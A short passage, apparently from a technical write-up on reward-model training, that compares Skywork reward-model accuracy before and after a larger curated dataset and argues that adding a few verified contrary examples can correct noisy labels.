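Wang and colleagues reproduce results that show how much new data can achieve. An older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5% on Easy and 49.3% on Hard. A successor of the same size, trained on the much larger curated collection of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. It improved on both splits, whereas patterning raised accuracy on one and lowered it on the other. However, the successor's training also differed in other ways. The curation required millions of pairs and a great deal of human and machine labour.

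A narrower correction can take much less work. In the example with 1,000 cases, 60 of the contrary cases had wrong labels and 40 had correct ones. Adding 21 new contrary cases with verified labels would give the correct answer a majority of 61 to 60. Because this would leave the ordinary cases unchanged, it would work even at 40% noise, where no weighting would.
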